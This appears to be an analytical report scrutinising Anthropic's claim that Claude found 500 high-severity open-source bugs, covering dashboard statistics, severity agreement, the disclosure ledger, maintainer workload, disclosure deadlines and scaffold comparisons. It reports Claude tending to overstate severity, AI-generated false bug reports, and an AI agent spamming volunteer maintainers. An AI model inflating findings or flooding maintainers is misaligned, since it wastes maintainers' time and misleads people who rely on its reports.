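Two months after the announcement, this search found only a dozen CVEs outside Firefox, and none in GhostScript, OpenSC or CGIF. It must have missed some, since the Ghost bug isn't on the list, probably because Ghost's developers credited Carlini without naming his employer. Many maintainers also fix bugs without requesting a CVE. The search is therefore weak evidence against the figure of 500, but it shows how little an outsider could then confirm from public records.

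### What "confirmed" means on Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic began publishing much more data in May. It had launched Project Glasswing in April, a programme to find and fix bugs in important software with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The dashboard that followed covers Claude's findings in open-source projects. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic gave these totals there:

| Stage | Findings |
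|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has sorted it. The firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic calls the 5,087 bugs in the last two rows "disclosed", meaning it has told the maintainers, not the public. It warns that the reports it sent directly may include false positives.

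The 94.2% includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, because a firm can confirm that a bug exists by running the program, but often nobody knows whether the maintainer will accept it until the maintainer has read the report. Anthropic calls the number of confirmed bugs only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to grow.

Suppose a firm reviews 100 findings and confirms 94, but maintainers say they already knew about 15 of those and won't fix another 20. The confirmation rate would still be 94%, even though only 59 of the findings were new bugs that maintainers planned to fix. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic hasn't published the real ones.

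The rate also doesn't necessarily apply to the 31,590 candidates that the firms hadn't reviewed. Anthropic sends bugs it considers critical or high severity to the front of the queue, so the firms haven't seen a representative sample. Because Anthropic hired the firms, they are less independent than Mozilla was in judging its own browser, though they have reputations to protect and some are well known for this kind of work.

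The best-sourced critic of these figures is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger of findings as they stood about five months into the project. Anthropic reported 421 patched bugs on the dashboard, but Garrity could find only 202 in the ledger. The three lists of advisories didn't match each other either.

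Garrity also questioned the confirmation rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. This objection is weaker than his point about the totals, because a withdrawal does not always mean that the bug was false. Anthropic says it also marks an entry as withdrawn when it has only edited the description and made a new entry for the same bug.

His other example, a Mythos scan of the download tool curl, is more worrying. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, received five findings from the scan. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug and only one was a vulnerability. Five findings are far too few to estimate an overall rate, but the case shows that most of a scan's findings can turn out to be false when the person who knows the code best checks them.

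Schneier, too, had become more sceptical by this time. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. The company has since released many more details.

Even if every figure on the dashboard is right, most are weak evidence about the February findings. Anthropic counts findings from Mythos Preview, related models and other Claude models together. In April, Carlini and colleagues called Mythos Preview "strikingly capable" at computer security, so its success rate may well be higher than that of the models that found the 500. The dashboard's rate also comes from checks by six firms, while Anthropic's own staff checked the first round of winter findings.

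### Claude, the firms and the maintainers disagree about severity

The dashboard is more useful on the question of whether Claude exaggerates. Anthropic compared Claude's first severity rating with an outside firm's rating for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
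| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

Claude's severity ratings matched the firms' for 88% of the findings. Where they differed, Claude's rating was higher 169 times and lower 56 times, so it tended to overstate severity. It did this most with bugs it rated critical. The firms agreed with only 56% of those ratings, though they usually lowered the rest by just one level, to high.

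February's claim was about "high-severity" bugs, so the more relevant test is whether the firms would rate a bug high or above. Claude rated 1,430 of these findings high or above, and the firms agreed on 1,373 of them, or 96%. This suggests that an outside firm would rate very few of those bugs below high. It is unclear whether the firms knew Claude's ratings before choosing their own. If they did, anchoring may explain some of the agreement.

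Garrity calculated that, of the findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He thought that Claude was probably making generic judgements, and that a prompt written by an expert in assessing severity might improve its ratings.

Anthropic attributes the gap in ratings to project-specific rules that maintainers apply but Claude doesn't have when it rates a bug. It says the firms take this context into account and so tend to give lower ratings. But the firms' ratings barely differ from Claude's at the line between medium and high. Ratings drop much more when the maintainer gives a view. The two comparisons cover different sets of bugs at different dates, which may explain part of the gap.

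Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes an overflow bug in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections. When copying part of a security certificate, the code checked the length of one field but then copied a larger block of data that contained it. Claude rated the bug high severity, while both the outside firm and the maintainer rated it medium. The faulty code is active only when a particular option is turned on, which may be one reason for the lower ratings.

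Another record, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VTJ2W5KM · graphicsmagick/graphicsmagick*, describes a bug in a program that converts images. A specially made image makes the program write one byte past the end of an 880-byte buffer. Claude rated the bug critical, and the firm rated it high. A single byte can sometimes be enough for an attack, but it gives an attacker little to work with.

Agreement between Claude and a firm doesn't guarantee that a severity rating is sound. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-0GNNMNPS · wabt* describes a crash in a tool that programmers use to convert WebAssembly, a format for running code in browsers, from text to binary. The tool crashes when someone uses a certain option on a malformed file, because it tries to read memory it shouldn't. Claude and the firm both rated the bug critical.

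The rating in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-YMN2QG55 · libjxl* is even harder to understand. The bug is in a library for opening JPEG XL images. Claude wrote that it couldn't determine the type of crash or the faulty line because the log contained no ASan report. Claude and the firm still rated the bug critical, the highest rating. The firm may have had better evidence than Anthropic published, but readers can't tell from the record why the bug was rated so highly.

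| Bug | Claude | Outside firm | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSC, 32-byte buffer | Low | Low | Low |
| wolfSSL, certificate copy | High | Medium | Medium |
| GraphicsMagick, one byte | Critical | High | No rating |
| wabt, invalid read | Critical | Critical | No rating |
| libjxl, unknown crash type | Critical | Critical | No rating |

In Garrity's sample, maintainers rated 51.3% of findings as high or critical, while Claude rated 91.5% that way. So at most about 56% of the bugs Claude rated high or critical can have stayed in that range (51.3 divided by 91.5). As a rough estimate, if maintainers had judged the 500 February findings the same way, they would have agreed that at most about 280 were high severity.

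This estimate could easily be wrong. It applies ratings of later models' findings to the winter's bugs, and it assumes that Anthropic's researchers did not change Claude's ratings during validation. If they downgraded many bugs to medium before counting, the figure of 500 would be more accurate. Still, "500 bugs that Anthropic considered high severity" is a safer description of the result than "500 high-severity bugs".

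### Can anyone trace the 500 in the ledger?

Anthropic keeps its ledger so that outsiders can later check what it knew about a bug, without learning anything that would help an attacker now. For each finding, it writes a document with the project's name, a description, the severity ratings and other details. It then runs the document through SHA-3-512, a standard formula that turns any text into a 128-character string called a hash. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, and changing even one letter in the document produces a completely different hash.

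Anthropic publishes the hash first. After the maintainer receives a report, Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it releases the project's name, the type of bug and the original document. Anyone can then run that document through the same formula and check whether the result matches the published hash.

A match proves that Anthropic had written that exact text by the time the hash appeared, but not that the bug is real or that Claude found it. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so confirming the date independently requires a copy of the ledger saved at the time. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, wrote to the oss-security mailing list the day after the dashboard opened in May that Anthropic had up to 1,611 entries. By November it had 7,349.

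The CGIF overflow is the only one of the three February examples with a clear match. Anthropic didn't commit its hash until 8 May, more than three months after CGIF released the patch. By then anyone could have written the same description from the patch, so the hash doesn't help show that Claude found the bug first. The public code change from January is better evidence.

The record also has no outside severity rating for the one February bug that outsiders can follow from discovery to publication. Claude rated it high, and the spaces for the firm's and the maintainer's ratings are empty.

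The ledger credits Mythos Preview with finding the CGIF bug, but Anthropic wrote in the dashboard's original text that it began using an early snapshot of that model to look for open-source vulnerabilities in February 2026. If the discovery date of 18 December is right, the credit must be a mistake and an earlier Claude model must have found the bug.

The error could affect other entries. Anthropic's tracker created the CGIF record on 29 March at 20:43:33, 41 seconds after the record for six high-severity GhostScript bugs, so Anthropic was probably loading a batch of older findings that day. Anthropic also credits the GhostScript bugs to Mythos Preview and gives no discovery date for them, but Trail of Bits reproduced them through OSS-Fuzz entry points, where Claude had worked over the winter. They could belong to the 500 or come from a later search with the newer model.

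The GhostScript record names the exact version of the source code and gives the commands for building each entry point and running the crashing input. An outsider with the input files could repeat the test quickly, but Trail of Bits sent them to the maintainers as an attachment, and the public record doesn't include them. The CGIF record doesn't include a crashing input either, or even a hash of one.

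Outsiders can't reliably count the winter's findings from Anthropic's ledger, even though they can filter it by date. Some records have no discovery date, and since August the dates have been labelled "discovered or logged", so a bug that Claude found in December and Anthropic logged in March could appear to come from March. No field shows whether a finding was part of the 500.

Anthropic has improved the ledger since some of the complaints about it, possibly in response to them. In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger left out the FreeBSD bug, the only one with a CVE number in the Glasswing announcement, and that it listed CVE numbers for only 14 of the 27 fixed bugs, though all 27 had one. By November the ledger included the FreeBSD bug, but it still didn't include the CVSS choices behind each severity rating.

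Outsiders could check the February figure if Anthropic published the ledger numbers of the bugs it counted and added to the ledger the ones it never entered. For most of these bugs, the need for secrecy would be a poor reason not to do this. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it makes a bug public, and that period ended by early May for any bug it had reported by 5 February.

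## Could maintainers keep up with the reports?

Before Anthropic sent out its first findings, the developers of the download tool curl had already lost a lot of time to false bug reports written by AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, described the problem in a July 2025 blog post called "Death by a thousand slops". About a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were AI slop, meaning fluent descriptions of bugs that didn't exist. People had sent plenty of bad reports too, and only about 5% of the total described real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for between half an hour and three hours.

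At that rate, the team had to read 20 reports to find one vulnerability. If three people each spent an hour on every report, that would take 60 hours of work in total, 57 of them wasted on the other 19 reports. At the end of January 2026, days before Anthropic's announcement, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports so that people would have less reason to send bad ones.

Other projects had similar trouble. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption library much of the internet uses, told Pogorelec that the AI reports of early 2025 were "appalling" (*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026). *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (Axios, March 2026) describes an AI agent that had to post an apology to one project and promise to do better at reading project policies.

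This is why Carlini and colleagues designed their checks to keep false positives low and sent patches that a person had reviewed. Carlini gave the same reason for holding back the Linux crashes he had not checked. He called them "potential slop" in a talk described in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*.

### What happened to the first reports

Some early fixes came very quickly. Anthropic found the Ghost and Firefox bugs separately from the search that produced the 500 bugs, but reported them in the same few weeks.

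| Project | When Anthropic reported | What the maintainers did |
|---|---|---|
| CGIF | 19 January 2026 | Released a fix the same day |
| Ghost | 15 February 2026 | Released a fix the next day |
| Firefox | Early 2026, 112 reports | Fixed most of them in version 148 |
| GhostScript | Not public | Fixed the code, but had made no new release by 20 February |
| OpenSC | Not public | Fixed the code, but had made no new release by 20 February |

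If Anthropic's dates are right, it reported the CGIF bug 32 days after finding it, and the bug was fixed less than a day later. During those 32 days, people were presumably checking the bug and writing a patch.

By early April, the Linux maintainers had accepted five fixes for bugs Carlini reported. One fixed the NFS bug, two fixed bugs in another file-sharing server, and two fixed bugs in the parts of the kernel that handle locks and batches of requests.

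Mozilla told Ben Asher and colleagues that it trusted their reports because they included minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches.

These cases are public because the maintainers fixed the bugs, so these fixes probably came faster than average. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the 500 bugs it eventually reported, or how many of those now have patches.

### Why fixing is harder than finding

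In the earlier example of the 32-byte buffer, Claude can prove the bug with a single 40-byte setting, but the maintainer has to choose between several fixes. Rejecting long settings may break the program for people whose long settings happened to work. Cutting them short changes what they mean without warning. A bigger buffer can still overflow, unless someone works out how long a setting can get.

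Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that an AI agent for writing patches must at least check that the vulnerability is gone and that the program still does what it should. They tested the first by trying to trigger the original bug again, and the second by running the project's own tests. They couldn't guarantee that a patch that passed was good enough to accept, since a project's tests cover only what somebody thought to test.

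Money also speeds up finding bugs much more easily than fixing them. Anthropic can start another hundred containers over a weekend, but a project with two volunteers can't quickly add a third who knows the code.

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, that companies using its Claude Security product had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic thought the main reason for the difference was that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't say how serious the companies' 2,100 vulnerabilities were.

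A finished patch still has to reach users. The project has to make a release, other software has to adopt it, and people have to install it. Meanwhile, an attacker can read the public code change and work out what the bug was. The Atlantic Council noted that Anthropic's models had already become better at exploiting flaws that maintainers had patched.

### From 90 days to 30

Anthropic follows coordinated disclosure, which means it tells maintainers about a bug privately and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline, usually 90 days. Without a deadline, a maintainer could ignore a bug indefinitely while users knew nothing about it.

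Carlini and colleagues warned in February that 90-day disclosure windows "may not hold up" against the speed and volume of bugs that language models find. Anthropic still used a 90-day window in its first policy, which it had published by 6 March. Ben Asher and colleagues explained that the company was following industry norms "for the time being".

Anthropic has since revised the policy, and the new deadlines apply to bugs it reports from 1 January 2027.

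| Rule | First policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical and high-severity bugs | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other bugs | 90 days | 45 days |
| Extension for a maintainer who is making progress | 14 days | 14 days |
| Usual wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Under both versions, Anthropic may publish some details as soon as a patch is out. Garrity thought the first version was contradictory because Anthropic promised both to publish details after a patch and to wait 45 days. More likely, Anthropic meant that it would first reveal that the bug exists and later explain exactly how it works.

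For a high-severity bug that Anthropic reports on 4 January 2027, the maintainer has until 3 February, or 17 February with the extension. The old deadline would have been 4 April. If the maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and publish at the deadline. If attackers are already using the bug, the target deadline is seven days, with up to seven more on request.

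Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks on average to patch. Thirty days is generous by that measure, but the average leaves out the slow bugs if it covers only those that already had patches, and 455 of the 530 bugs were still open in May. For example, if maintainers fix one bug after 10 days and another after 18, while a third is still open after 80, the average for the patched bugs is 14 days.

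Anthropic may not apply the deadlines strictly. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that Anthropic had left undisclosed for more than 90 days, and another 168 that would reach 90 days within a month. The revised policy also lets the company depart from its deadlines for "various reasons".

Under the revised policy, Anthropic also won't send a project a large number of findings without first trying to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain, unless attackers are already using the bugs. It labels reports that came from AI and marks each suggested patch with its origin. It generally accepts the maintainer's view of a bug's severity, but the seven-day target still applies to a bug that attackers are using, even if the maintainer rates it low.

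### Reports are arriving faster than patches

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives most of the programme's totals for 22 May, and Anthropic's dashboard gives the totals for 2 November. Both sets of totals cover many more bugs than the original 500.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers had answered | 1,451 (91%) | 3,635 (71%) |
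| Bugs with a known patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reports that skipped outside review | 1,129 (71%) | 3,225 (63%) |

The share of bugs with a patch doubled, as expected when maintainers have had more time, but the number without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 164 days, Claude added about 91 candidates a day to Anthropic's list, while the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by about three. Maintainers also answered a smaller share of the reports, although some had only just arrived.

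Anthropic gave two reasons in May why the patched count is too low. Many maintainers still had time left before the deadline. Some fix bugs without publishing an advisory, in which case Anthropic relies on Claude to search for the change. For example, a count based on public notices would have missed many of the Firefox fixes.

Some of the 5,087 reports will also never lead to a patch, because maintainers consider the bugs harmless. Others may be false positives. More than 12% of the bugs that need fixing must therefore have been fixed, but nobody has published enough data to determine how much more.

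At least part of the gap comes from older reports. Even if all 629 known patches were for bugs Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 970 of the 1,596 reports made by then would have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 970 were probably duplicates, and most of the early reports were about bugs Claude had rated medium or low. Still, a 30- or 45-day deadline would have passed for many of these bugs long before any patch that Anthropic knows of.

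Anthropic acknowledged in May that, in addition to the counting problem, maintainers were struggling to keep up. Several had told it that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. At that point, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity bugs still to report.

### Sending reports without outside review

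Other maintainers wanted more reports. Mozilla had asked for unsorted crashes early in the year, and by May more projects were asking Anthropic for unreviewed findings. A project with its own security staff can often check a crashing input in minutes, so it gains little by waiting weeks for an outside firm's opinion.

By 2 November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports directly. Nearly two-thirds of the reports had bypassed the outside firms. This seems hard to reconcile with the policy, which says a human researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed every finding Anthropic sends. Anthropic's own staff may have checked some of these reports, but the dashboard doesn't show how many.

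The raw reports also seem to have included many duplicates. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *OSS Scanner* in October that maintainers who asked for unreviewed findings had received nearly 5,000. The November figure is lower because Anthropic removed duplicates of its own findings and some findings it had withdrawn. If the two figures count the same kind of report, over a third of what maintainers received was redundant or mistaken, and someone at each project may have had to identify those reports.

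Better information about a project can prevent some of the wasted effort. Claude rated a bug in Temporal, a system for running long business processes, as critical. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would already need to control an area holding a privileged internal credential. Claude couldn't easily tell from the source code how people set the system up.

The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of open-source projects, tried to supply this context in advance. According to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, committees responsible for 75 projects wrote descriptions of what each project trusts, what it leaves to whoever runs it, and what it doesn't count as a security problem. The descriptions covered more than 180 code repositories. A project has to do most of this work only once, whereas it might otherwise have to explain the same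 assumption in reply to every mistaken report.

### OSS Scanner

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that projects choose to join. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, of which people had managed to review only about 6,000.

The service resembles OSS-Fuzz but uses Claude instead of fuzzers. A core maintainer applies through a public repository and supplies a contact address and a file that builds the project. Claude scans the code without internet access, and other AI agents check the results. The project then gets a bundle of reports by email, without anyone at Anthropic reading them first. Each report includes an explanation, a way to reproduce the bug and, where possible, a patch.

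Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity. They can also pause the reports or leave. A finding has no deadline unless Anthropic later confirms the finding by hand, which may start a 90-day period. The shorter deadlines would presumably apply to reports from January.

The early results were good. Professional testers examined 97 findings that Claude had rated critical or high, from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for a normal report, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL said that 72 of the 74 reports his project received were valid, and that five became CVEs. Stenberg, whose project had received a lot of slop in 2025, said the scanner had found one of the worst curl vulnerabilities of recent years.

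Stenberg is a particularly useful witness because most of the findings in curl's first Mythos report were false. He wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that he had awaited that report "with great anticipation".

Cornelißen pointed out that the sample gives no information about medium- and low-severity findings, which could take up much of a maintainer's time. It also came from an early version of the scanner, and the testers normally check findings for Anthropic. wolfSSL's result partly addresses the first point, since 72 of its 74 reports were valid. It also shows how much work a good scan can create, because a project might have to consider 72 real bugs when only five need a public security notice.

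His other main objection was that Anthropic had shifted the checking to maintainers, who already have to write the fixes. They must verify every report and patch themselves, keep the reports confidential until they fix the bugs, and accept a $1,000 cap on Anthropic's total liability. He describes the terms fairly, but the objection matters less because the service is optional.

It is harder to answer his complaint that OSS Scanner helps the projects that need it least. Anthropic says in *OSS Scanner*, its guide for maintainers, that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious bugs. A library with two volunteers still has to wait for Anthropic's reviewers. Two days after the launch, Cornelißen found nine projects in the repository, including Bitcoin Core and the package manager Homebrew.

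### Should Anthropic report everything at once?

The main argument for reporting bugs quickly is that someone else may find them. Aisle, another company that searches for bugs with AI, found an OpenSSL vulnerability and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same one. Garrity also noticed several entries in Anthropic's ledger where the patch seemed to come before the report. If two companies can find the same bug within months, an attacker might find it too, and maintainers can't fix or even prioritise it while it is still in Anthropic's queue.

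A bug report protects users only if somebody acts on it. Suppose Anthropic finds 50 bugs, ten of them dangerous, in a project that can fix five a month. If Anthropic reports all 50 unsorted with a 30-day deadline, the maintainers will on average fix one dangerous bug in time, and the other nine will become public without a patch. If Anthropic reports the dangerous ones first, five a month, the maintainers can fix all ten within two months.

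Anthropic could get the same result by sending all 50 reports at once, with the most severe bugs listed first and no deadline. That would also let maintainers correct the ranking, which they often need to do. In this example, the harm comes much more from poor sorting and a deadline the project can't meet than from the number of reports. So it makes sense to send everything quickly to projects that ask for it, as OSS Scanner does, and to agree on a pace with the rest.

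Anthropic paces its reports, and the deadline for each bug starts only when it sends the report, so a bug could wait in its queue for six months without missing a 30-day deadline. Cornelißen identified the opposite risk in OSS Scanner, where a real vulnerability can be forgotten in a project's inbox because no deadline applies. Anthropic could reduce both risks by publishing how long bugs wait before it reports them and by reminding projects about serious findings they haven't answered.

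The smallest projects are short of people who can write and review fixes. Anthropic partners with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process reports. On 25 June, Anthropic also became one of around 20 founding members of Akrites. *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes Akrites as a shared security response team for critical open-source projects, with one standard disclosure process.

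## How much of the result came from the model rather than the tools around it?

Carlini and colleagues built very little tooling around Claude, so they credited the results to Claude. In February, they wrote that Opus 4.6 was "notably better" than earlier models at finding high-severity bugs, but published no figures for the earlier models.

A simple scaffold was enough to find many bugs, but that doesn't show that a better model made the difference. An older model might have found nearly as many if someone had run it 20 times at each OSS-Fuzz entry point, and perhaps nobody had paid for that before. Ruling this out requires giving an older model the same task.

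### What older models found

Carlini tried older models on the Linux kernel. According to Michael Lynch's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, then about eight and six months old, found only a small fraction of what Carlini had found with Opus 4.6. This is the most direct evidence that the model made the difference, but it concerns Linux rather than the 500 bugs, and Lynch gives no numbers.

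The comparison may also exaggerate the gap. If Carlini counted how many of Opus 4.6's bugs the older models found again, Opus 4.6 would also have missed some of them on a second attempt. Suppose it has a 10% chance of finding each bug in one run. Ten runs would find a given bug about 65% of the time, so a second set of ten runs would find only about two-thirds of the bugs from the first. A fair test would also rerun Opus 4.6 and count any bugs that only the older models found.

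Both older models also came out before Opus 4.5, the release in which Carlini saw the largest improvement. The comparison therefore covers two upgrades, and the one to Opus 4.5 may account for most of the difference. Carlini said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had been a similar improvement, and that he didn't understand much of why the models get better.

Three other tests changed the model and kept the method much the same:

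| Tested by | Older model | Newer model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4.1: 7 zero-days | GPT-5: 22 zero-days | 3.1 times |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Sonnet 4: new bugs in about 2% of targets | Sonnet 4.5: 5% | 2.5 times |
| Carlini and colleagues, April 2026 | Opus 4.6: about 250 to 275 mild crashes | Mythos Preview: 595 | 2.2 to 2.4 times |

In each case, the newer model found two or three times as much. The April test is the closest to the search that produced the 500, because it ran each model once on the same 7,000 or so OSS-Fuzz entry points. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, while the worst crash from Opus 4.6 reached only the third of five severity grades. Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's cheaper model, did about as well as Opus 4.6, so the ability wasn't unique to Opus 4.6.

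None of these tests includes Opus 4.5. In the October test, running Sonnet 4.5 thirty times added far more than upgrading from Sonnet 4 did. The script that restarts the model for each run is about the simplest scaffold possible, but it still counts as one of the tools around the model.

### Do better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

Carlini argues that an elaborate scaffold often helps one model and hinders the next. In November 2024 he began writing one for a study in which language models attacked machine-learning systems. He let the model edit only six files and run only three Python commands, because with more freedom it would break the machine. When he ran the study again in March 2026, newer models tried to start jobs in the background so they could read code while they waited. This was a good idea, but it works only if the scaffold allows it.

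His other example was a science benchmark from Princeton. By his account, Opus 4.5 scored about 40% with the researchers' scaffold and about 92% when he replaced it with Claude Code, itself a well-developed scaffold. This is good evidence that a badly fitting scaffold can hide what a model can do. But the model was the same both times, so it is also evidence that the choice of scaffold can more than double a score.

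*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects similar cases from general programming tasks. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, a larger gap than the spread between models on either scaffold. In another case, an agent's score rose from 80% to 100% when its developers cut its tools from 15 to two. This supports Carlini's point that less can be better, though developers still have to choose well what to keep.

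He said he could "almost certainly scaffold this better and probably find some more bugs", but that another model would be out by the time he finished. He compared this to the years when game developers hand-tuned their code for one processor, knowing that the next would run ordinary code just as fast. The tuning was still worthwhile for developers selling a game that year. Building a better scaffold may likewise be worthwhile now for a security team that pays for its own tokens, since a good scaffold can also cut costs.

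### Experiments that would settle it

Anthropic published no controlled comparison for the 500. Three experiments on the same code would help most:

| Change | What it would show |
|---|---|
| An older Claude model, with the same scaffold and 20 runs per entry point | How much the newer model added |
| The same model in a more elaborate scaffold, at the same cost | How much the simple set-up missed |
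| A newly configured fuzzer alone, at the same cost | How many of the 500 needed a language model at all |

A fourth comparison would remove the feedback Claude gets from ASan while it works. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerability discovery, makes a similar comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max passed 55% of the benchmark's tasks with feedback and 50% without. That difference is smaller than one might expect from Anthropic's emphasis on checking, though other models may depend more on feedback.

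Even with all these results, nobody could assign the model a fixed share of the credit, such as 80%, because the model's contribution depends on the scaffold. Suppose an old model finds 50 bugs with a simple scaffold and 300 with an elaborate one, while a new model finds 500 and 550. Upgrading the model adds 450 bugs with the simple scaffold but only 250 with the elaborate one, because the elaborate scaffold already does some of the work that a better model would otherwise do.

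### Systems with more built around the model

Six months before Anthropic's announcement, the finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge took the opposite approach. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code and records of all seven systems. Each team had up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and its system had to run for about 143 hours without human help. The scores include points for patching bugs as well as finding them.

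| System | Score | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | Many independent bug-finding modules that share inputs |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | Fixed workflows, with models only where older tools fall short |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | AI agents that work through a list of suspected bugs |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 23 separate strategies, each a small script |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 53 components under one control system |
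| BugBuster | 105.0 | Mainly fuzzing, with models supplying starting inputs |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | A task distributor that runs fuzzers and several models |

Zhang and colleagues also ran the fuzzer-only test that Anthropic's work lacks. With 16 processor cores and up to six hours per entry point, fuzzers found 34 of the 63 bugs in the scored challenges, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven systems each found between seven and 16 bugs that the fuzzers had missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mostly to language models. However, 15 of these 22 bugs were in challenges that specified which recent code change to examine, a much bigger hint than Claude had.

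The scores are poor evidence about which design finds the most bugs, because several systems broke down. One project, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space for its compiled entry points, which probably caused both Buttercup and RoboDuck to fail. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system reliably running plain fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three. Because complicated systems have more parts that can fail, this supports Carlini's preference for a short script, though his reason was different.

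The seven systems also found 25 real zero-days in ten projects. Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that their system, which came fourth, found six. Anthropic's 500 is 20 times the seven systems' total, but Anthropic probably searched far more code. The scored challenges came from 24 repositories, so the finalists found about one zero-day per repository. If Anthropic searched about 1,000 projects, as in its later tests, it found about one for every two projects. This comparison is very rough, because seven systems searched the contest's code and nobody applied the same severity standard to both sets of bugs, but the totals alone don't show that a newer model with a simple scaffold finds more than older models with elaborate ones.

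Google's Big Sleep and OpenAI's Aardvark are less helpful here, because each company chose its own model, tools and targets. Big Sleep gave a model a debugger, a code browser and a way to run programs. In 2024 it found a memory bug in the database SQLite that extensive fuzzing had missed (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*). Carlini mentioned Aardvark as one of several tools meant to propose patches as well as find bugs. He acknowledged that people who tried hard could already get earlier models to find real bugs, but he thought the change was that it no longer took much effort.

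### Changing the model and the scaffold separately

The closest independent test to Anthropic's work came in June 2026. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Augur*, ran two models in three scaffolds, with the same entry points and a limit of four hours and $100 for each target. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The scaffolds were Claude Code with a simple request to find bugs, the contest winner Atlantis, and the researchers' own system, Code-Augur. They used 39 bugs from the DARPA contest and 24 that developers had recently disclosed, and also counted any others the systems found. These are the totals for both sets:

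| Scaffold | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 45 | 65 |
| Claude Code | 55 | 80 |
| Code-Augur | 100 | 117 |

Claude Code beat Atlantis with both models, so a simple setup can do better than a prizewinning system from the previous year. But Atlantis relies heavily on fuzzing, had far less computing power in this test than in the contest, and failed to run on two of the targets.

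Claude Code found 25 more bugs with Sonnet 4.6 than with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Keeping Sonnet but replacing Claude Code with another scaffold, Code-Augur, raised the total by a further 37. The scaffold therefore mattered at least as much as the model in this test. But the two models are of roughly the same generation, so an older Claude model might have done much worse than either.

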